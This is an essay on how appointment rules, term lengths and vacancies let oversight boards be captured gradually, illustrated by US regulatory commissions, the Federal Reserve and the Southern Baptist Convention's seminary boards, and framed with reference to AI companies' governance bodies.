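# How Appointment Rules Let Oversight Boards Be Captured over Time, and What That Implies for AI Labs

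## How oversight boards are filled, and how fast a majority can change

An oversight board supervises an organisation's managers on behalf of a mission, a membership or the public. It usually meets a few times a year, hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can request information, but it rarely runs anything itself. Such boards oversee central banks, universities, charities and churches, and now some companies that build AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve AI developers' safety policies, found that only three of the developers had oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI's committee, the Safety and Security Committee, can review decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board of directors,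 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the directors.

How a board uses these powers depends on its members, so whoever appoints them will eventually decide what the board does, and can do so without breaking any rules. How long this takes depends on a few provisions in statutes, charters and bylaws, most of which get little attention until there is a dispute.

### The rules that decide who sits on a board

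A board seat's appointing authority is the person or body with the right to fill it. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company. The US president nominates the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, which leads the country's central bank, but the Senate must confirm them. On a self-perpetuating board, which is common among charities, the sitting members choose their successors.

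A confirmation requirement needs a further rule for when the confirming body does not act. *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits* (Chilton, Epps and colleagues, 2021) found that many proposals for reforming the US Supreme Court lacked such a rule, perhaps because inaction seemed unthinkable before the Senate declined to act on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee.

How fast a majority can change also depends on how long terms last and when they end. Fed governors serve for 14 years, and one of the seven terms ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. Staggering terms this way means that only part of the board can change at once. The Federal Reserve says its long, staggered terms insulate it from day-to-day political pressure. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, allows companies a more modest version, in which they divide directors into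 as many as three classes, with one class up for election each year.

A board member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it, and a ban on second terms removes that reason. A Fed governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed, though one who finished somebody else's term can then serve a full one.

Removal power is the right to end a member's term early, either at will or only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026) lists 16 federal boards and commissions whose statutes limit removal to stated causes, with terms of three to 14 years. A fixed term without such a limit may discourage a dismissal but cannot prevent it. Even a statutory limit does not always protect a member. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president had lawfully dismissed a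 Federal Trade Commissioner without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In Delaware companies, shareholders can normally remove a director without cause, but if the board has staggered classes they need cause unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

Members also die or resign before their terms end. On the Fed Board, the successor to a governor who leaves early serves only the rest of that term. If a term ends before a successor is confirmed, the governor may stay on, which is called holding over. Delaware directors hold over as well. Without holding over, slow appointments would leave seats empty, and a board with too many empty seats can lack a quorum, the number of members it needs to act lawfully. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. A company's bylaws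 can lower it to one third, and a nonprofit's certificate can lower it further.

The last group of rules determines who can change the others. In Delaware the bylaws fix the number of directors unless the certificate of incorporation does, so whoever controls the bylaws can often add seats. Adding seats to change the majority is called board packing. A faction that is losing 5–4 on a nine-member board needs only two new seats, and the right to fill them, to win 6–5. There are some rules the board can't change. For instance, if shareholders adopt a bylaw on the votes needed to elect directors, the Delaware Code forbids the board to amend or repeal it. Outsiders may also hold an override, a right to change or abolish a board's powers without its consent. Long terms and strong protection against removal do little to prevent capture if a faction's allies hold a majority in another body that can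 rewrite both by resolution.

### Capture, persuasion and accountability

Capture is a lasting change in which a board comes to serve a group it should check or be independent of. The term comes from the study of government regulation. Writing in ProMarket, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes it roughly as regulation that consistently favours the regulated industry over the public interest, though he concedes that "public interest" is hard to define. Carpenter suggests asking whether policy has moved away from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. For a private board, the nearest equivalent to those statutes is the founding charter, which may be vaguer than any statute.

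Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when special interests make regulation less useful to the public than it could have been, and strong when the regulation does the public more harm than good. They suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and far fewer from strong capture.

Slow capture is capture by filling seats as they fall vacant, with every step lawful under the existing rules. It differs from persuasion, in which the same people keep their seats and change their minds. A famous 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, doesn't distinguish between the two. Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the older the commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". That could happen through new commissioners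 or through old ones growing comfortable, and the remedies would be quite different. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, although it records only what one interested observer expected. They complain more generally that students of regulation mistake plausibility for proof. The same problem arises with slow capture. A shift in a board's decisions after its membership changes is grounds for suspicion, but comparing how the old and new members voted would be a better test than the timing alone.

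Lawful accountability is harder to distinguish from capture because the two can look the same. Voters elect a new president, the president fills vacancies with people who share the winning platform, a new majority forms, and policy changes. Whether this is capture depends on the board's relationship to whoever fills its seats. The board is working as intended if its founding rules make it answerable to that authority, but the same sequence defeats its purpose if it exists to restrain that authority or stand apart from it. Opponents tend to disagree about which relationship applies, as Southern Baptists did after 1979, and counting seats cannot resolve that disagreement.

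### The arithmetic of replacement

Counting seats shows how fast control of a board can change. If a board has N seats and terms of T years that end at even intervals, N/T seats open each year. If a single authority with new intentions starts filling every vacancy, its appointees hold a share t/T of the board after t years, and half of it after T/2 years. On a ten-member board with ten-year terms, one seat opens each year, so the new appointees hold half the seats after five years. A strict majority requires a sixth seat, which can take up to another year.

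Real boards turn over faster, because some members leave before their terms end. Let h be the yearly rate of early departure. A seat still has its original occupant after t years only if the term has not run out, which is true of a share 1 − t/T of the seats, and if the occupant has not left early, which has probability e^(−ht). Multiplying the two gives the share of old members still in place. Everyone else is new:

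share replaced after t years = 1 − (1 − t/T)e^(−ht), for t up to T

With T = 10 and h = 5%, the share of old members left after 3.9 years is 0.61 × 0.823, or almost exactly half. The new authority has therefore filled half the seats in about 3.9 years instead of five, and by year five it has filled 61%. The formula assumes that the authority does not reappoint old members.

| Term length | Half replaced, no early departures | Half replaced, 5% leave early each year | Half replaced, 10% leave early each year |
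|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 14 years | 7 years | 5.0 years | 3.8 years |
| 18 years | 9 years | 5.9 years | 4.2 years |

Early departures speed up turnover most on boards with long terms. If a tenth of the members leave early each year, lengthening the term from five years to 18 delays the replacement of half the board by only a little over two years. Even with life appointments, half the members would be replaced within seven years.

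The Fed Board has the longest terms of the 16 protected federal bodies, but its members typically leave well before those terms end. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* puts the mean length of service since 1936 at 6.8 years and the median at 5.2. A 14-year term therefore has about two occupants on average, or slightly more than one early departure. Ignoring reappointments and empty seats, that gives an early-departure rate, h, of roughly 7.6% a year. At that rate half the board changes in about 4.3 years, instead of the seven it would take if everyone served a full term.

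Jimmy Carter appointed a majority even sooner. He became president in January 1977, and the fourth scheduled vacancy was not due until January 1984. But service dates compiled by the Congressional Research Service show that four of the seven governors were Carter appointees by late July 1979, two and a half years into his presidency.

A board member's term is naturally measured against how long the appointing authority expects to hold power. A president who serves eight years fills four of the Fed's seven seats, a majority, through scheduled vacancies. Under the leading proposals for the Supreme Court, in which nine justices would serve staggered 18-year terms, the same president would fill four seats, one short of a majority. These figures assume that no sitting member already sympathises with the new authority. An authority with three sympathisers among seven members needs only one vacancy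 to gain a majority, and one that can dismiss members at will does not have to wait for a vacancy.

### Boards that choose their own successors

A self-perpetuating board fills its own vacancies, so its makeup can start to change without a new outside authority taking office. The majority chooses every new member, including the replacements for members of the minority. Suppose a five-member board splits 3–2 on an important question. If one of the two dissenters leaves, the majority picks a replacement who agrees with it and leads 4–1. If the other dissenter leaves too, the majority can do the same and lead 5–0, even though no outsider has gained anything.

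The majority on the same board can also lose control. If one of its three members leaves first, the board is split 2–2 and neither side can choose a successor. If a second member of the old majority leaves before the deadlock ends, the former minority outnumbers the other side 2–1 and can fill both empty seats, giving it a 4–1 majority. The Delaware Code allows this by default, because a majority of the directors still in office can fill vacancies even when they are too few for a quorum. The remaining member of the old majority therefore cannot block the appointments by staying away.

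Suppose every member is equally likely to be the next to leave, and members split 2–2 never compromise. The first departure comes from the majority three times in five, and the second then comes from the same side half the time. Control therefore reverses in 30% of cases, and in the other 70% the original majority ends up stronger than before. A reversal starts with a majority member leaving early, which is not rare. If each member has a 5% chance of leaving early in a given year, the chance that at least one of the three majority members does so is about 14%.

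A majority can plan for a member's retirement without leaving the seat empty, because by default a Delaware director who resigns effective at a future date may still vote on the successor. A sudden death or an abrupt resignation can leave a seat empty. If the board deadlocks, a stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint a custodian. The court may do so when divisions among the directors threaten irreparable injury and the stockholders cannot end them. If the corporation is a charity, the applicant must also send the papers to the state's attorney general.

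A group that chooses its own members can also drift from its original views over many rounds of replacement, without any faction planning it. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) models a committee of fixed size whose members each hold an opinion represented by a point on a line. When a member's term ends, the committee chooses between that member and a rival, and each voter backs the candidate whose opinion is closer to their own. Under simple majority rule, the committee can drift any distance from its starting point, because each replacement may shift the middle of the group, which then decides the next vote. Requiring even one vote more than a majority limits the drift, and higher thresholds limit it further. If the vote must be unanimous, a newcomer's opinion can fall outside the original range by no more than the width of that range.

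This theorem assumes that someone picks the candidates to cause as much drift as possible, so it measures how exposed a board is to drift, not how often boards do drift. A higher threshold causes more deadlock. On the five-member board, requiring four members to agree on each newcomer would stop the 3–2 majority from entrenching itself, but it would leave seats empty whenever the two sides could not agree.

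Alon and colleagues also studied growing groups, and in one model a founder's veto over individual candidates did not give the founder control over the group's direction. They placed the founder at one end of the line and let the group consider only the closer of two candidates to the founder. When admission also required votes from more than half of the members, new members came from closer and closer to the opposite end. The founder's preferred candidate can win a majority only when most members are on the founder's side of the midpoint between the two candidates. As the group grows, pairs that meet this condition come increasingly from the far end.

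### Appointments in layers

Many organisations put another body between the ultimate authority and the board. For example, members might elect a president, who appoints a committee, which appoints the trustees. A similar chain linked the presidency of the Southern Baptist Convention to its trustees.

When one oversight body appoints another, the delays add up. Suppose a new authority fills seats on body A, which fills seats on body B by majority vote. Nothing changes on B until A has a new majority, which takes about half of A's term length. B's own majority then takes another half-term to change, so the total delay is about (T₁ + T₂)/2, where T₁ and T₂ are the term lengths of A and B. Two layers with ten-year terms take ten years, or about 7.8 years if 5% of members leave early each year. A layer with one-year terms adds only about six months.

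Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* explains that private-sector boards choose the presidents of the 12 regional Fed banks, subject to approval by the Board of Governors in Washington. The bank presidents' five-year terms all end together, in years ending in one or six. If governors left only when their terms expired, a US president who wanted to influence those posts through the Board would need about seven years to gain a majority of governors, and might then wait up to five more for the next round of renewals. A new majority could avoid that wait by dismissing the bank presidents. The Board has never done this, and the law is unclear on whether it would need cause. The regional boards would still choose the successors, subject to the Board's approval.

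Layers slow recovery as much as they slow capture. For example, a faction might control appointments to body A for six years and then lose that control for good. With ten-year terms and no early departures, it wins a majority on A in year five and keeps it until year 11, because the seats that open between years six and ten belong to members who were there before the faction arrived. Through A, it gains a majority on B in year ten and holds it until year 16. Its majority on B therefore begins four years after it lost control of appointments to A. Rules that keep a majority in place after its sponsors have lost power elsewhere produce lock-in, and designers who add layers for safety should expect some of it.

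### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formula counts appointees, but appointees do not always vote as their sponsors hoped. In *Term Limits and Turmoil*, Sundby and Sherry (2019) simulated how the abortion precedent *Roe v. Wade* would have fared if Supreme Court justices had served 18-year terms since 1973. The result depended largely on whether the simulated justices put the appointing president's views ahead of precedent, so two boards with identical turnover could behave quite differently.

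In *Co-opted Boards*, a study of company boards, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office, which is the same quantity as the share replaced in the formula. As this share rises, chief executives become less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay rises without a matching increase in its link to results. Because directors are supposed to oversee the chief executive, this is close to slow capture on a small scale. These are tendencies across many firms, so they are a poor guide to how any single director will behave.

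Appointing authorities also change, often before they have appointed a majority. By late May 2026, Donald Trump had been president for more than five years over two separate terms and had appointed three of the seven sitting Fed governors. Jimmy Carter appointed four in half that time. Interrupted control can make an authority take much longer to appoint a majority than the formula predicts, and luck in the timing of vacancies can slow it down or speed it up.

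Members can also time their departures to influence who picks their successors. A member who dislikes the current appointing authority may stay until a friendlier one arrives, and a loyal member may leave early so that the current one can fill the seat. Chilton and colleagues simulated how staggered 18-year terms would have changed the Supreme Court between 1937 and 2020. The actual court spent 60% of that period with at least three quarters of its justices appointed by presidents of one party. Any of the leading term-limit plans would have cut that time by almost half, because justices could no longer time their departures to suit their party. But with the court more evenly balanced, roughly 60% of the simulated appointments came when it was split 5–4, where a single new justice can change which side has the majority.

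## Regulatory commissions and the faith in staggered terms, 1914 to 2024

In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police unfair methods of competition. Its five members serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress reused parts of this design for dozens of other commissions over the next century, expecting it to stop any president from quickly taking control of a commission.

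### Why Congress wanted independent commissions

Lawmakers usually justified regulatory commissions by citing the need for expertise. When the House debated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1886, one member argued that a commission would regulate railways better than inflexible rules written in advance. Long, staggered terms were meant to let specialists learn a complicated industry without answering to each new administration.

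Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, point out that Congress gave equally complicated work, such as regulating food and drugs, to agencies under direct presidential control. They think political calculation better explains why Congress made other agencies independent. In 1971, for example, President Nixon proposed a consumer safety agency inside a cabinet department. Democrats in Congress distrusted his ties to business, and Congress instead created an independent Consumer Product Safety Commission with staggered seven-year terms.

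Devins and Lewis also report that Congress insulates more new agencies when the president's opponents control it. The Regulatory Review's *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* disputes this, noting that only one political science study had addressed the question and that its design was flawed. Lewis (2018) responded to the critics in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*.

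Presidents have usually resisted these limits, but they can also benefit from them. Whoever is president when a commission opens appoints all its first members, and staggered terms keep some of them in office after the next election. Staggering therefore slows capture by the next president but can lock in the current president's influence.

Party limits are older than the FTC. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) traces them at least to an 1882 law against polygamy in Utah. The law set up a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party. Nobody seems to have recorded why Congress included the limit. By Woodrow Wilson's presidency, senators were saying that such limits would reduce partisan bias and encourage decisions based on expertise, though they did not explain how.

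### Humphrey's Executor

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whom President Coolidge had appointed. Roosevelt dismissed him over policy, not misconduct, because Humphrey supported big business and opposed the New Deal. Humphrey died the following year. Teaching American History's *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* explains that his executor then sued for the unpaid salary.

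In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what the FTC's statute meant before deciding whether it was constitutional. The government argued that the statute's three listed causes for removal did not rule out others, which was how the Court had read the same words in a customs law in 1903. The executor's lawyers replied that the customs law had set no term of office, so limiting removal to the listed causes would have given officials their jobs for life. The FTC Act did set a term, and the Court agreed that this made the cases different. It held that Congress had meant to allow removal only for the listed causes.

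The answer to the constitutional question depended on the kind of work the commission did. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had held that the president could freely remove a postmaster. It now confined that rule to "purely executive officers". The Court reasoned that FTC commissioners mainly did legislative or judicial work, such as carrying out standards that Congress had set and assisting the courts. Congress could therefore set their terms and forbid their removal without cause during those terms. The Court left offices that fell between a postmaster and an FTC commissioner for later cases. The decision was unanimous and stood until the Court overruled it in June 2026.

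Even while the precedent stood, it protected commissioners only until their terms ended. Presidents still chose their successors, subject to Senate confirmation, so the independence it gave a commission depended on how often seats became vacant.

### How soon presidents gained a majority

Devins and Lewis first suspected that vacancies came so often that the legal protections hardly mattered. In 2001 George W. Bush quickly appointed three members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and by 2003 it had relaxed its rules against owning both newspapers and television stations.

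To find out whether this was typical, they collected appointment records for 12 commissions from Warren Harding's presidency, which began in 1921, to Bush's. Each of their 90 observations covered one commission during one president's first term. They measured how long the president's party took to gain a majority, and how long the president's own appointees took to become one.

Presidents waited nine or ten months on average for their party to hold a majority. Those who succeeded someone from their own party waited only a month or two, because they often inherited a majority. After a change of party, the wait was 13 to 14 months. Presidents needed 26 months on average to appoint a majority themselves, which is about what the replacement formula gives for half of a board with five-year terms and a few early departures. In a tenth of cases they never appointed a majority, mostly because the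 presidency ended early.

If commissioners vote with their party, a president gains control once the president's party has a majority. Gaining control takes about twice as long if commissioners follow whoever appointed them. Party seems to matter more, at least at the FCC. The legal scholar Daniel Ho analysed roughly 100,000 votes by 46 FCC commissioners between 1965 and 2006 and found that party membership strongly predicted how they voted, even after accounting for the appointing president's party. But the FCC is reputed to be unusually political, so other commissions may differ.

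Party limits help explain why a new president's party can gain a majority before the president has appointed most of the members. Feinstein and Hemel use the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has five members and one term ending each June. Without a party limit, President Obama could have left Donald Trump five Democratic commissioners in January 2017, and Trump would have had to wait until June 2019 to appoint a third Republican. With the limit, Trump would inherit at most three Democrats and could gain a majority when the first of their terms ended. The limit therefore makes a majority easier to reverse, in addition to guaranteeing the losing party some seats.

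Over time, presidents took longer to win party majorities on commissions. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed an average of 20 months, partly because the Senate had become slower to confirm nominees. Devins and Lewis therefore abandoned their original suspicion and argue instead that presidents waited longer for a majority but could count on its loyalty once they had it, because the parties had become more united and presidents screened nominees more carefully for ideology.

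They call this last conclusion "impressionistic", and some of the evidence is thin. For example, they compared Supreme Court cases involving four commissions. In the 1970s, commissions and the Solicitor General, who represents the government in that court, filed competing briefs in two of 68 cases, and between 1995 and 2004 in none of 157. Conflicts were so rare even in the 1970s that the drop is weak evidence about presidential control.

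In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, Devins (2026) puts still less weight on formal rules than in earlier work, arguing that ordinary politics matters more than agency design or court rulings on removal. Devins places much of the responsibility on Congress for failing to defend its own powers.

### Did party limits change who got the seats?

A party limit has little effect if the president can find someone in the other party who shares the president's views. A 1976 Senate study of the FCC and FTC concluded that presidents of both parties had done this. James Quello, a Democrat whom Nixon appointed to the FCC, had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

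Feinstein and Hemel examined whether this was still happening. They identified 722 people whom presidents had appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, and found usable records of political donations for 578 of them. A statistical model placed donors with similar giving patterns close together on a scale from −2, the most liberal, to 2, the most conservative. This table shows the average scores:

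| President | Appointees from the president's party | Appointees from outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reagan | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Clinton | −0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| George W. Bush | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Obama (2009–14) | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Reagan's appointees from outside the Republican Party averaged close to the centre of the scale. Obama's Republican appointees were about as conservative as George W. Bush's. Party limits had a modest effect until the early 1990s and a much larger one afterwards.

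The change has two main explanations. Devins and Lewis emphasise pressure from the Senate, where the opposition can hold up the president's other nominees until it gets a loyal party member for its seat. The Senate also began to approve nominees in batches more often. Ho found that it confirmed 24% of nominees within two days of another nominee before 1980, and 48% afterwards.

Feinstein and Hemel think a shrinking choice of candidates matters more than Senate pressure. As conservatives left the Democratic Party and liberals left the Republican Party, presidents had fewer like-minded people to pick from in the other party. If Senate pressure were the main cause, Obama should have chosen Republicans who were more liberal after November 2013, when the Senate stopped requiring 60 votes to end debate on such nominees. But over the next year, his appointees to these seats were slightly more conservative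 than before. One year of appointments is a small sample, but Feinstein and Hemel also found no sign that the gap depended on whether the opposition controlled the Senate.

They argue that party limits became effective because the parties changed, which the drafters of the statutes could neither control nor foresee. The legal wording may matter less than it seems. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has no statutory party limit, only a custom dating from the Eisenhower years, yet its appointees showed a similar gap.

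Presidents can also evade the party limits, because most of these laws cap one party's seats without reserving any for the other. They have rarely done so. Of 216 appointments to seats closed to the president's party, only seven went to independents. An exception is the US Commission on Civil Rights, an advisory body outside the study, where at most four of the eight members can come from any one party. In 2003 and 2004 two of its Republican members re-registered as independents, and George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. Justice Department lawyers approved, reasoning that only the members' current affiliations counted.

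### Resignations, chairs and empty seats

A president who wants early control of a commission needs members of the other party to leave, and they have good reason to stay. According to Devins and Lewis, after the White House changed party, commissioners from the new president's party left an average of 11 months before their terms ended, while those from the opposition left only about four and a half months early.

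New presidents inherit more vacancies after a change of party, 0.76 per commission compared with 0.39 otherwise. But the extra vacancies are in seats that the new president's party had already held, so filling them only restores the party's previous share. Outgoing presidents contribute to this by giving their own party the seats with the most time left.

Early resignations also became less common. Between 1930 and 1980, the average commissioner left nine to 17 months before the term ended. By George W. Bush's presidency, the average was two months. A quarter of the commissioners who left during Bush's first term had stayed past the end of their own terms, compared with about 15% during Eisenhower's first term.

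Naming a new chair is faster, because at many commissions the president can promote a sitting member without waiting for a vacancy. The chair usually directs the staff and controls the agenda, so an ally in that post can delay unwelcome proposals even before the president has a majority, though passing new rules still takes votes. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC under Clinton, acknowledged that he "naturally" preferred to have White House approval for the chair's agenda.

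Presidents can also fill their own party's seats promptly and delay filling the others. If the opposition leads 3–2 and loses a member, leaving the seat empty produces a 2–2 tie and prevents the opposition from acting alone. Once the president's party has three seats, leaving the other two empty doesn't change vote outcomes, but it removes the people most likely to dissent or warn Congress.

Too many empty seats can stop a commission from working. In 2007 the Consumer Product Safety Commission could not issue new rules because one of its three seats was vacant. A Senate dispute over a single nominee also threatened to leave the Federal Election Commission without a quorum. A president or Senate faction that wants less regulation may be content to leave seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board is especially likely to lose its quorum because its members cannot stay on after their terms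 expire.

### The Federal Reserve's 14-year terms

Supporters of the Federal Reserve in 1913 worried that presidents would use monetary policy to win elections, or reverse it whenever the White House changed hands. Congress first gave the appointed members of the Fed's board ten-year terms, then lengthened them to 14 years in 1935. That is twice the FTC's seven-year term, but so many governors leave early that they serve an average of only 6.8 years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

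The Fed's long terms still made a difference for some presidents. Devins and Lewis left the Fed out of their main figures, but note that neither Kennedy nor Nixon obtained a majority there in his first term. Among the commissions in those figures, Carter was the only president who had failed to win a party majority, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At the Fed, however, early departures soon gave Carter's appointees a majority.

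### Capture by politicians and capture by industry

Staggered terms, party limits and removal protection mainly restrain the president. They do much less to stop a regulated industry from lobbying for sympathetic nominees. A commission captured by a politician should change its decisions when a rival wins the presidency and replaces its members, while one captured by an industry should keep favouring that industry under presidents of both parties.

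Protecting a board from political capture can make industry capture easier. Roosevelt wanted to remove Humphrey partly because Humphrey supported big business, but the FTC's statute restricted his power to do so. Some of the Fed's early backers wanted to reduce political influence on its board while giving bankers more influence.

The NLRB offers some of the clearest evidence of appointments that benefited business. Earlier presidents had usually filled its management seats with people acceptable to both employers and unions, but Reagan chose members who questioned the board's traditional role. Research that Devins and Lewis cite found that boards under Nixon, Ford and Carter ruled against employers about 80% of the time, while Reagan's board did so about half the time.

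The mix of cases may also have changed, since unions tend to bring more ambitious cases when they expect a friendly board. If they took only their strongest cases to Reagan's board, the real shift was larger than these figures show. But Reagan screened nominees for loyalty to a deregulatory programme, so the shift is at least as consistent with a president pursuing an agenda that benefited employers as with employers capturing the board.

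The next two presidencies provide more direct evidence of outside pressure. The legal scholar Joan Flynn found that George H. W. Bush and Clinton nominated moderates to the NLRB. The National Right to Work Committee, which opposes compulsory union membership, and its Senate allies pressed both presidents for more ideological choices. The committee is an advocacy group, not a regulated company, but its campaign shows how an interest group can influence appointments through the Senate. Flynn concluded that the Senate had seized control of the NLRB. Devins and Lewis disagree because they think presidents usually want the same nominees as their own party's leaders in the Senate.

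## The Southern Baptist Convention, 1979 to the 1990s

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its churches govern themselves but jointly pay for missionaries, a publishing house and six seminaries. Boards of trustees oversee these institutions and appoint their leaders. In 1979 a group of conservatives, who thought the seminaries had drifted from Baptist beliefs, began electing presidents of the Convention in order to change the boards. The president does not choose trustees. Opponents known as moderates held most of the seats, and over the next two decades the conservatives replaced them, mostly by waiting for their terms to end.

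### From the president to the trustees

Churches send voters, called messengers, to the Convention's annual meeting in June, where they elect a president for a one-year term. Under the Convention's constitution, a president may be re-elected once and must then wait at least a year before serving again.

The president appoints a Committee on Committees, which nominates a second committee, now called the Committee on Nominations and known in the 1980s as the Committee on Boards. Under the current rules, messengers elect this second committee. It spends a year choosing candidates for trustee seats, and messengers vote on them at the next annual meeting. Cabell (2023), in *How SBC Executive Committee and Entity Trustees are Elected*, counts 68 members on each committee, two from each of 34 states or regions. Trustees have staggered terms, but all members of each committee serve for one year and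 leave together, so a new president never shares the Committee on Committees with a predecessor's choices.

This chain takes two years to work. The first committee meets during the convention's June meeting and the second meets the following March, according to The Pathway (2015), a Missouri Baptist newspaper. When messengers elected the Memphis pastor Adrian Rogers president in June 1979, the committees that would produce the next year's trustees already came from his predecessor, Jimmy Allen. *Seek Long Range Control of SBC Boards* (Druin, 1980) reported that Rogers was still finishing his own committee appointments in April 1980. Those appointees met in June 1980 and named the Committee on Boards, which proposed its first trustees in June 1981.

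Renewable terms made the change slower still. Trustees of the national boards serve four-year terms and can serve two in a row. Seminaries can set their own terms, and new seminary terms were five years in the nominations published by Baptist Press (2025). Among seminary trustees eligible for another term, 22 were renominated and only three were replaced, all of whom belonged to churches outside the state their seat represented.

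If nominating committees in the 1980s were equally reluctant to drop a sitting trustee, each seminary seat opened about once every ten years. The new presidents' appointees would then have filled another tenth of the seats each June, reaching half in 1985 and a majority in 1986. If every trustee had left after one term, these appointees would have had a majority by June 1983.

### The plan and the presidential elections

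Paul Pressler, a Houston lawyer who later became an appeals court judge, met the seminary student Paige Patterson in New Orleans one evening in March 1967. The meeting later became a legend among Southern Baptists, but Patterson writes in *Southern Baptist Theology* that they made no grand plan that night. As their friendship developed, they tried to work out why every earlier attempt at reform had failed.

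In one such attempt, in 1970, messengers voted 5,394 to 2,170 to have the denomination's publisher recall and revise a commentary on Genesis. The publisher hired a new author, whom most conservatives also distrusted. The vote suggests that conservatives could already win a majority at an annual meeting, but it affected only one book and left the publisher's trustees in place.

Pressler and Patterson decided to learn the bylaws and concentrate on the presidency. Each church could send up to ten messengers, but often only the pastor and the pastor's wife attended. By filling the unused places, the two men could change the result without persuading any moderates. They also decided to keep presidential candidates away from the organisers, to protect the candidates from criticism in the denominational press. Patterson admits that this "fooled no one", though reporters could not trace the candidates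 to the organising meetings.

They campaigned mainly on inerrancy, the belief that the Bible contains no errors, even in history and science. Patterson explains that ordinary Baptists understood the issue and that moderates would find it harder to avoid than a long list of complaints.

Patterson expected conservatives to gain control of the boards in six years and fill every seat in ten. Both estimates fit a board on which each seat opens once a decade. He later called the ten-year estimate "laughable" because mistakes and setbacks stretched the effort to 20 years.

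Patterson described the plan openly in April 1980, first to a meeting of laypeople in Dallas and then to a reporter. The aim, according to Druin, was to decide who became president for at least four years in a row, and perhaps ten, and so control trustee nominations. Pressler had organisers in every state convention and wanted laypeople in every local association of churches. The organisers had invited at least 560 people to the Dallas meeting, but only 14 came. Rogers said he knew nothing of the effort and was "amazed and mildly disappointed" by it. But he also said he would always try to appoint people who believed in the integrity of scripture, which was all the plan required of him.

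Rogers won on the first ballot in 1979, and conservatives won every presidential election through 1990. The table shows which trustee elections each president influenced. The last column assumes that seminary trustees serve five-year terms and that everyone eligible gets a second term.

| President | Elected in | Trustee elections influenced | Seminary seats filled by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|---|
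| Adrian Rogers | 1979 | 1981 | 10% |
| Bailey Smith | 1980, 1981 | 1982, 1983 | 30% |
| James Draper | 1982, 1983 | 1984, 1985 | 50% |
| Charles Stanley | 1984, 1985 | 1986, 1987 | 70% |
| Adrian Rogers | 1986, 1987 | 1988, 1989 | 90% |
| Jerry Vines | 1988, 1989 | 1990, 1991 | 100% |
| Morris Chapman | 1990, 1991 | 1992, 1993 | 100% |

Attendance peaked in Dallas in 1985, when 45,519 messengers re-elected Stanley. Even then, the messengers were only about 0.3% of the convention's nearly 15 million members. In New Orleans in 1990, Chapman beat the moderate Daniel Vestal 58% to 42% in an election that many moderates had considered their best chance to win since 1979.

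### When the majorities changed

The best-documented change happened at Southeastern Seminary in North Carolina, widely regarded as the most liberal of the convention's six seminaries. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) investigated the change and published its findings in *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1989). The AAUP exists to defend professors, so its sympathy for the faculty was predictable, but it recorded the votes and dates in detail.

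In February 1987 Southeastern's president, Randall Lolley, recommended two new professors. A committee of trustees questioned one of them, the theologian Elizabeth Barnes, for three hours on subjects such as abortion and whether Adam and Eve had existed. The committee's chair measured her answers against the Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy, a declaration by evangelical leaders, which Southeastern had never adopted. The committee backed her 4 to 1. The night before the full board met, some members pressed the others to change their votes, and one who refused later wrote of still feeling "the knots on my head". The board approved Barnes 14 to 13.

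Three months later, in June 1987, new appointments gave the inerrantists a narrow majority, and by June 1988 it was decisive. This was about a year later than the table implies. Either seats turned over more slowly than assumed, or some of the new trustees did not vote with the inerrantists.

Most of the new trustees had no earlier connection with Southeastern and had never visited its campus. Lolley left in spring 1988. Enrolment fell from 1,246 in autumn 1984 to 803 in autumn 1988, but the new majority cannot have caused the whole decline, because it took control only in the last year of that period. The board did not oppose everyone the old majority had hired. In 1988 it voted 22 to seven to grant tenure to Roy DeBrand, the other professor recommended in 1987.

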